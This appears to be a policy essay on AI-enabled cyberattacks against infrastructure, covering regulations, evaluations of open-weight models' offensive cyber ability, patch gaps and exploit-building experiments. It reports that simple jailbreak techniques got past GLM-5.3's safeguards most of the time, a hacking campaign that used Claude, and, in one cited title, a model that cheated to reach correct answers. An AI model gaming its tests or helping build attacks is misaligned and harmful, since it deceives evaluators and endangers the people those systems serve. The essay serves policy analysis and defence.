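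Murphy and Stone, like Zhuo and colleagues, expect cheap AI attacks to reach organisations that attackers used to pass over for better targets. They add that people without technical training can carry them out. AI may also remove clues that help investigators identify attackers, such as reused code and working hours, so the risk of arrest will deter fewer people.

They conclude that the usual debate about whether AI favours attackers or defenders is largely irrelevant to these organisations. That debate assumes that defenders invest as the threat grows, and trailing-edge organisations mostly don't. Withers similarly observes that many organisations rely more on attackers' limited resources than on strong defences of their own.

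Murphy and Stone think a company that waits until attacks become common to spend more on security would be too late, because many other victims would be trying to hire the same few specialists, and replacing old systems can take years. Their main example is the credit agency Equifax. Years before hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017, an audit had identified eight problems with how Equifax installed software fixes. The company set deadlines for dealing with these problems but left important ones unresolved.

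The paper argues convincingly that attacks will increase, but its case is weaker on how much, because it relies on surveys and individual cases and doesn't estimate the number of extra attacks. Its argument also differs from the one about disasters. A wave of thefts from small shops would confirm Murphy and Stone's prediction without threatening the power supply. Both arguments apply to places like an underfunded water utility, which may have weak defences and a whole town depending on it.

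An attack on infrastructure can do far more damage than the attacker's profit would suggest. WannaCry, a 2017 attack that spread from computer to computer, disrupted Britain's health service and caused over $4 billion in losses worldwide, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. In 2021 the group accused of attacking the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline denied meaning to cause shortages. A utility with little worth stealing therefore can't assume that it is safe.

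Murphy and Stone recommend letting people sue companies that lose their data through inadequate security, with a legal minimum for reasonable security. For smaller organisations, which may not respond to the threat of a lawsuit, they recommend subsidised security audits. Audits alone would not have protected Equifax, which already knew about its problems. For infrastructure, a minimum standard that regulators can enforce before an attack seems more useful than a right to sue afterwards.

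### What triggers a duty

Existing and proposed rules differ in what an organisation has to do, sell or suffer before they apply to it.

| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Running a medium-sized or large organisation in a listed sector | Manage security risks and report significant incidents | In force, though some countries are late |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Selling a connected product in the EU | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents; later, design products securely and supply updates | Reporting began in September 2026; most other duties start in December 2027 |
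| US CIRCIA | A substantial incident or a ransom payment at a covered organisation | Report it | Final rule awaiting White House review in November 2026 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Providing an essential service, or certain services to other organisations | Manage security risks and report incidents | Still a bill in October 2026 |

NIS2 comes closest to what the argument about disasters requires, because its duties apply before anything goes wrong. It covers energy, water, health and transport, among other sectors, while most banks follow a separate EU regulation with similar aims. Organisations under NIS2 must consider the security of their suppliers. They must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

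The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024. Poland's president signed its law in February 2026 but also referred it to the Constitutional Tribunal. The law covers more than 10,000 companies and institutions, with fines of up to €10 million, according to Gontarek's *Ustawa o KSC podpisana* (2026). The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported in August that Ireland was still not compliant. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* describes the bill that would put the directive into Irish law.

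The Cyber Resilience Act deals with suppliers directly. It covers hardware and software expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Woollacott reports in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that tighter reporting deadlines began on 11 September. The duty to supply updates may matter more for infrastructure. In 2014, after researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, owners of some industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to pass on a simple repair. Murphy and Stone note that the repair never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business, and no duty on a manufacturer can solve that problem.

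CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, is much narrower. It requires a utility to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), but not to prevent either. Congress passed the Act in 2022, but the duties begin only once a final rule from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA had planned to publish the rule in May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure*, and then in September. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the rule was still awaiting White House review.

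The UK bill would extend existing duties on essential services to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers, and would let regulators designate critical suppliers. In August the government considered further measures, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. An amendment of 19 October would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

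Britain has also tried a voluntary approach. SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026) counts 60 signatories, including Microsoft and Vodafone, but not Jaguar Land Rover, Co-op or Harrods. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. It may help companies that already want better security, but the power company in the example still loses money by buying protection.

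### AI laws that define danger by the size of the harm

Some laws put duties on the developers of AI models instead. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

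This definition is designed to capture the worst case rather than the average. If criminals used a model for a thousand separate thefts of $1 million each, the total would reach $1 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. The law also covers fewer cyberattacks than the headline figures suggest, because a cyberattack falls under that part of the definition only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a gang closely directed a model to shut down a power grid might therefore fall outside that part, even if many people died.

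New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The agreed version requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

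The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no such number. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its final version, from July 2025, lists cyber offence among four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. This risk covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can raise it by making such attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. The code therefore covers both what a model adds (marginal uplift) and how large the resulting attack could be (the worst case).

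The AI Act applies to any model that a developer makes available in the EU, for instance by publishing it on Hugging Face. But the safeguards in the Act's code of practice weaken once a model's weights are public, as De Gregorio noted of the third draft. A water company still needs its own defences, because attackers can choose a model whose developer has not committed to any safeguards.

Withers proposes that US federal law make developers liable only for large-scale harm to people who had nothing to do with the model, because users and customers can protect themselves through contracts or choose another product. Withers would also make regulators consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of tools already available, including foreign ones. This would limit the burden on developers, but it would introduce the problem of the moving baseline, in which each release looks harmless compared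 with the last.

### Can a large enough disaster justify anything?

Critics object that worst-case reasoning can justify almost any cost. If an official imagines a disaster costing $10 trillion, a rule that lowers its yearly chance by 0.01 percentage points appears to be worth $1 billion a year. Nobody could show that the rule had failed, because the change would be too small to observe.

The same reasoning can support opposite policies. A strict deadline for installing updates might prevent a catastrophic attack, but it might also push thousands of organisations into installing a faulty update on the same day. Withers cites the worldwide disruption from a flawed CrowdStrike update in July 2024 as a warning. Because both sides can describe a disaster, doing so doesn't settle which policy is better.

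Supporters can partly answer this by comparing rules with each other. Suppose two rules cost the same and aim to prevent the same disaster, but one reduces the chance of that disaster by twice as much. That rule is the better choice whether the disaster would cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. Officials can use this comparison to rank measures, but not to decide how much to spend in total. The total depends partly on how much people are willing to pay for safety, which is a question of values.

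A related objection is that the probabilities are guesses. That is true, and a period without a catastrophe does little to improve them, but a decision may require only a rough judgement. In the example at the start of this section, the rules have to lower the yearly chance of disaster by 0.26 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 0.1% should reject the rules, because even perfect ones couldn't lower it enough. At an estimate of 2%, the rules are worth accepting if they would prevent about one disaster in eight. Between those estimates, the decision depends on how well the rules work, which engineers can at least investigate.

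### Reports instead of repairs

Compliance can also take time away from security. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of official discussions, describes how a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The people writing those reports may also be the ones trying to remove the intruder. Flack (2026) describes a similar overlap between British and European rules in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*.

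The burden could be large. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* reports that the proposed CIRCIA rule would affect 316,244 organisations. If each spent only 20 hours a year on compliance, the total would be 6.3 million hours, or the full-time work of over 3,000 people. Compliance may also fail to prevent breaches, since Equifax had audits, written policies and a security executive but still missed a vulnerable system.

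CISA has taken the complaint seriously enough to ask for more advice on the rule's "scope and burden", the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reported in February. In September the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that a lot of attention had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Withers also wants regulators to align their rules so that defenders have time to adopt new tools. A single report that every agency accepts would meet much of the objection, and the government would still get the information.

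This objection is much stronger against duties to document security than against duties to provide it. A water company can write a recovery plan that doesn't work, but a regulator that asks the company to switch off its network for a day and keep the water running will find out whether it does.

### Rules that are useful either way

Some measures are worth having whether AI ends up helping attackers or defenders more. One is to remove basic mistakes from products before anyone buys them. In 2007 MITRE, an American nonprofit, listed 13 "unforgivable" kinds of flaw that developers should easily catch. Withers found that most of them still appear on MITRE's list of the most stubborn dangerous weaknesses. These flaws help attackers of every skill level, and fixing them doesn't require advanced AI.

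Operators themselves want another such measure. In November, associations of infrastructure companies asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of a law that encourages businesses to share information about threats (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Sharing a warning takes little effort, and it can help other companies whether attacks are becoming more or less common.

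Duties to prepare for failure help in a different way, by limiting the damage however the failure began. Suppose the power company in the earlier example could shorten the blackout from three days to one by paying $3 million a year for manual controls and staff who can use them. If the damage falls in proportion, each blackout costs $1,360 million less. At the original 1% yearly chance, the expected saving is $13.6 million a year. That rises to $27.2 million if AI helps attackers and the chance doubles, and drops to $5.4 million if AI helps defenders and the chance falls to 0.4%. The manual controls are worth their cost unless the yearly chance falls below about 0.22%, and even then they would help after a storm or a faulty update.

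## First point of difference: what attackers already have

Supporters of open release think attackers already have most of what a new open-weight model would give them, while supporters of restricted access think the best closed models can do things that attackers can't yet get elsewhere. Researchers have begun to test these factual claims, mostly by measuring how many months open models are behind closed ones. Finding out how many extra attacks a release causes is much harder.

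### How far behind open models are

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurements in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out how an unfamiliar program works. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suit experts with over ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released by Z.ai in June, did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model released five months before it.

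AISI also had the models attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

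AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 attempts with Opus 4.5, 21 with GLM-5.2 or about 840 with V4-Pro. Extra attempts can raise the chance that an unreliable model succeeds at least once, unless the attack requires a step that the model can never do.

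However, The Last Ones has no staff watching for intruders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Real defenders would make the biggest difference to models that often fail. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the open model Kimi K3 on the same network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten runs (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

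If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts on the same network will succeed at least once 65% of the time. If the owner notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 10%. But an attacker who tries ten poorly watched networks once each will succeed once on average. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody has given it a way in.

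CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cyber ability. This agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported a longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

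### Why the estimates differ

Another group, Lyptus Research, measured the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by how long a person would need to do them. It found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

| Measured by | Open models | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
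| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | Length of task | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the difference may come from the date the lag is counted from. In the 23 October issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compared "today's" best open model with the best closed models of six to seven months before. Counting back from late October leads to late March or April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and counting from then would make the lag only four to five months. The August date is better for measuring a head start, because the head start ends on the day attackers can download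 the model.

The kind of task matters too. The security firm Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in roughly the same overall range as Opus 4.6, but the model completed none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, although it often managed the early stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once each, the firm's best result for an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3.

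Researchers also have to decide what counts as catching up. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, and Kimi K3 completed it once in July. Open models were only about three months behind when measured by the date of first success, but Kimi K3 was still far behind on the average number of steps.

Memorised material can distort test results. Irregular reviewed successful runs in which GLM-5.3 had found flaws planted in open-source code, and concluded that memorised code had contributed to about 80% of those runs. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so this doesn't necessarily change the gap between open and closed models. For AI in general, though, *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. It also says that private tests might overstate the gap, because researchers often run open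 models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

A test by Japan's AI Safety Institute at first understated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The records showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After the testers changed three settings that control how the model receives and keeps its own reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

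If the institute had stopped after its first test, it would have reported that the new release added nothing. An attacker who downloads a model can keep adjusting its settings until it works, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. CAISI measured about 9.8 points for GLM-5.3, partly because it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed only one.

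### Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The tests found that GLM-5.3 has a strong ability to build complete working exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview had in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper concludes that the release significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though it can also help defenders.

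Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and the result also supports its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. But other testers have found similar weaknesses. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help in ten exploit-building tasks. CAISI has no product to sell, although it belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

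The exact failure rate doesn't matter much for a determined attacker, who can remove GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether. The result for Claude matters more, because an open model adds more to what attackers can already do when the safeguards on similar closed models work.

Fasano and colleagues' result covers only simple techniques, and skilled attackers have sometimes got further. In 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which hackers had used Claude to do most of the work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first such campaign that AI conducted almost entirely. Anthropic discovered the campaign through monitoring, but only after the hackers had made considerable use of the model. So a closed model adds to the baseline, though less than it would without safeguards.

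### What a lag in months measures

Lyptus Research's figures make it possible to convert the lag between open and closed models into a difference in capability. Since 2024, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled about every 5.7 months, which is also Lyptus's estimate of the lag. Open models can therefore complete tasks about half as long as closed models can. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, they could complete tasks only a quarter as long.

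Money can also matter more than the lag. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers charge by the token. When Lyptus let the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Without the extra tokens, a gain that large would take about ten months at the recent rate of progress. If open models respond to extra tokens in the same way, an attacker who spends five times as much could more than make up for a six-month lag.

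The best closed models have also improved since these studies. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help.

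GPT-6 Astra came out in September. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model will be able to do the same between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the big jump that closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating it within five months, at least at building exploits.

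Measuring marginal uplift instead means comparing a new open model with what attackers could already use. In the Japanese institute's 41 tasks, GLM-5.2 never reached ExploitBench's highest level, while GLM-5.3 reached it in eight. In seven of those eight, GLM-5.3 could run arbitrary code on the target, which Kimi K3 had failed to do in any of CAISI's tests. Saxe's claim in July that attackers already had good open models was true in general at the time, but GLM-5.3 still added an ability that the leading open models had lacked. The next open model may add much less, even if it is just as far behind the closed ones.

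A shorter lag can therefore mean a larger uplift. Suppose open models have been a year behind, and a developer then releases one that is only three months behind. Attackers gain nine months of progress on top of the normal improvement between releases. The release has given them most of what they now have, but a reader who sees only the three-month lag might conclude that they had nearly all of it already.

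Tests also measure only part of an attack. The Japanese testers ran one component of a web browser without the protections that surround it in a real browser, and used flaws that were already public. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says that to use a Firefox exploit that Epoch built with GLM-5.3, a criminal would also have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

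In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, however, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. He worries that AI agents running privately could transform it by helping across many tasks. He still opposes restrictions on open models, which is consistent with this worry because he thinks restrictions would fail.

An invented example shows why he may be right to worry. Suppose an attack has five stages and a criminal has a 50% chance of completing each one, so the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one stage, exploit building, certain to succeed raises this to about 6%. A model that raises every stage to 75% makes the attack succeed about 24% of the time. A test of exploit building alone would rate the first model as more dangerous, even though the second helps the criminal more.

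### What attackers have done with open models

Evidence about real attacks is much thinner than evidence from tests. The security practitioner Adrian Sanabria reviewed it in September in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026). He found that attackers use AI where it works well, for instance to improve phishing messages, copy websites and carry out some parts of an attack. But he had seen little evidence that creating zero-days with AI was becoming normal, or that attackers were using more zero-days at all. His best guess is that they don't need to, because years-old flaws still get them into enough networks.

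If so, the most dramatic test results concern an ability that ordinary criminals don't yet need. That supports the case for open release, but only while old flaws remain plentiful. If defenders fix them, criminals will have more use for a model that can build new exploits. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job, and he was writing less than three weeks after GLM-5.3's weights were released.

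Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

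The wave of disclosures is weak evidence against his original view. A disclosure means somebody found a flaw and reported it, and that person is usually a defender. An incident counts as harm from open weights only if an attacker used an open model against a victim.

A few reports come closer to this. The Japanese institute mentions attackers who put open-weight models on cloud computers they had hijacked. This shows that some attackers want to run models privately, and that they may not pay for the computing power. Booz Allen reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had used "autonomous capabilities" against several government organisations in an Asian country. This would be important if the attackers used an open model, but the description fits a closed one equally well. Booz Allen also sells cyber services to governments and argues for spending more on them, so the claim needs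 more detail before readers can rely on it.

Known cases also give a biased picture. Anthropic has records of requests to Claude and can publish a report when someone misuses it, but when someone runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine, nobody else has those records. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and open models in another 100, and investigators identify the model in half of the closed cases but only one in twenty of the open ones. The public record would show 50 attacks with closed models and five with open ones. The small number of known cases is therefore not proof that open models do little harm, though the missing records are not evidence that the harm is large either.

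A controlled trial could fill part of the gap. Researchers could ask people to break into a test network, giving a random half of them an open model while the others use search engines and existing tools. They would need to test beginners and professionals separately, because the benefit could differ greatly between the two groups. If the model raised beginners' success rate from 1% to 20% and professionals' from 80% to 85%, it would mainly create new attackers. If only the professionals improved, the number of attackers would stay about the same, but the most dangerous ones would become more effective.

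Public results from trials like this are scarce for cyberattacks. AISI's difficulty levels describe the tasks a model can complete when researchers set it up properly, so they can't replace such trials. A beginner might choose a poor target, give bad instructions or fail to notice that the model had gone wrong.

### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a count of real attacks that used open models and that monitored closed models would have blocked. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 break-ins and find that the attackers used an open model in 200 of them. They then send the same requests to the best closed models available to the public, with safeguards on, and rephrase any refused request several times, as a real attacker would. The closed models block the attack in 120 of the 200 cases.

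Open weights as a whole could account for at most those 120 cases. The true number would be lower, because some of the attackers would have used a stolen password or an old flaw instead. To judge the newest open model, the investigators would also repeat the 120 attacks with the best earlier open model. If the older model succeeds in 90 of them, the newest release accounts for at most 30 of the 120, which is another instance of the accumulation problem.

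The hard part is finding out which model an attacker used. Investigators could focus on cases where they recover equipment the attacker used, such as a seized computer or a hijacked cloud machine with the model still on it. These cases wouldn't be typical, because careful attackers leave less behind, but they would provide much better evidence than a general rise or fall in attacks.

If even these investigations found almost no attacks that keeping the models closed would have stopped, supporters of open release would be right about the models released so far. If they found many, and older open models couldn't have done the same work, delaying the newest release would probably have prevented some attacks, at least until another developer published an equally capable model.

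## Second point of difference: whether fixes arrive before attacks

Once attackers have a capable open model, the damage they can do with it depends on how many flaws they can still use. Supporters of restricted access expect a head start to reduce that number before attackers get the model, while supporters of defensive acceleration expect the number to keep falling in the long run. Both assume that finding more flaws leaves fewer usable ones.

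Finding a flaw doesn't protect users by itself, because attackers can exploit it until users have installed a fix. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and there is now some evidence about the steps between discovery and installation.

### Companies that repair their own code

The best evidence in defenders' favour comes from Firefox. Its maker, Mozilla, searched the browser with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 early in 2026 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. It then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and in April it fixed 271 more in version 150. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account of this work. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026).

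Microsoft has also sped up. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), it fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. Most of the roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing each found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month, bringing the total past 10,000. Anthropic reports that several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Other companies used Anthropic's Claude Security, which runs on a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

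These companies own the code they repair, so they can assign engineers to it without having to persuade anyone outside the company that a flaw is real. Firefox also downloads its own updates, so most users get the fixes by restarting the browser. Holley's optimism is reasonable for products like Firefox, but much software has neither paid engineers nor automatic updates.

The 271 fixes also don't show how many flaws remain in Firefox. Mythos Preview found 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 had found about two months earlier, so the earlier search missed most of them, and the later one may have missed many too. Mozilla could estimate the remainder with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two models search the same version separately, and each finds 200 flaws. If 160 are the same, each model found 80% of what the other found, so there were probably about 250 flaws, of which both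 models missed about ten. If only 40 are the same, there were probably about 1,000, of which both missed about 640. The estimate is too low if the models tend to miss the same flaws.

### Reports that wait for a repair

Repair is much slower in open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

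Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they conventionally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but that average can only include flaws already fixed, and the hard ones may still have been waiting.

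The 90 days ran out in August for everything Anthropic had reported by 22 May, so that reason can be checked. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, did so using the ledger in which Anthropic publishes the progress of its findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in September. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported a newer VulnCheck count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

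| Anthropic's ledger | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed, as a share of both | 9% | 4% |

Over that period the number waiting grew by 2,770 and the number marked as fixed grew by 15. At that rate, finding more flaws would only lengthen the queue, but the ledger probably understates repairs. Anthropic had updated it in bulk only twice by September, when the company's dashboard showed 421 flaws fixed, more than double the ledger's figure. Garrity couldn't reconcile the two figures. Even 421 is less than 2% of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed at the time, most of which it had not yet reported to anyone.

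Not all of those 26,153 findings are dangerous. Where the ledger gives severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that about 91% of findings are genuine, because the ledger lists more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weak because the other 2,287 entries were still unresolved.

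Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He suspects that something is wrong with the data, and he objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust. Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because they would help attackers. But it could publish accurate totals without that risk, and outsiders need those totals to judge whether the scheme works.

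Waiting is also risky because other people may find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Such rediscovery supports the long-run argument, since fixing a flaw deprives attackers of it only if they would otherwise have found it. But it also suggests that attackers with a similar model may find some of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has found and not yet reported.

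### The exploited share

The number of publicly recorded vulnerabilities has risen sharply. Notable organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). By mid-November, the 2026 total across all severity levels had passed 100,000, more than twice the 2025 total, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

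Because the total doubled, that steady percentage means the number of exploited flaws doubled too. In round figures, 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 exploited flaws, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The share would have had to fall to 0.7% for the number to stay the same. That might have happened if AI had mainly been finding trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, so the steady share is some evidence that it hasn't been.

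The number of exploited flaws can double without the number of victims doubling, because an attacker may use one flaw against three companies and another against 30,000. The figures also include only exploitation that somebody noticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws recorded in November. Most of the recorded flaws had probably been in the software for some time, and flaws are usually fixed around the time they are recorded.

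The effect on an organisation therefore depends on whether it installs the fixes. One that installs them all promptly has removed up to 100,000 weaknesses that an attacker might have found later, but an organisation that installs none still has all those that affect its software, and attackers now have a public list of them. The scaling model predicted this split between patched and unpatched machines.

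### From a published fix to a working attack

In the past, attackers needed scarce expertise to turn a published fix into an exploit, which gave users time to update. WannaCry, for instance, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the fix.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested how much time remains between the release of a fix and a working attack on the flaw it repairs. The researchers gave several models, without internet access, 18 recent fixes to one component of Firefox. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. With its safeguards off, Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, built two.

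Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before Mozilla releases the version containing it. For these 18 flaws, the median wait was 19 days. The full patch gap is longer, because it also includes the time between the release and a user restarting the browser. Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders, and organisations often take weeks or months to repair other products.

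Attackers can turn a fix into an exploit even when the source code is secret. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so attackers first see a fix when the update comes out. Given 21 such updates, Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits, for about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11. Mythos Preview would have finished before any of those machines had received the update.

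The Firefox tests used the component without the rest of the browser. Attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Mythos Preview also wasn't openly available to attackers in June.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch AI, 2026) describes an experiment on the whole Firefox browser with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model available by October. The team imitated an unsophisticated attacker and gave the model only what was public when each Firefox version came out. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer, and no provider's safeguards intervened. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

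Preparation, including building a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000, and each successful attack then cost about $1,000 in computing. Spread over six versions, the total comes to nearly $18,000 per version. An attacker who used the same set-up for a year of weekly releases would pay under $3,000 per version. The preparation cost would probably deter a casual criminal, but an organised group could spread it over many attacks, and anyone who shared a finished set-up would save others most of it.

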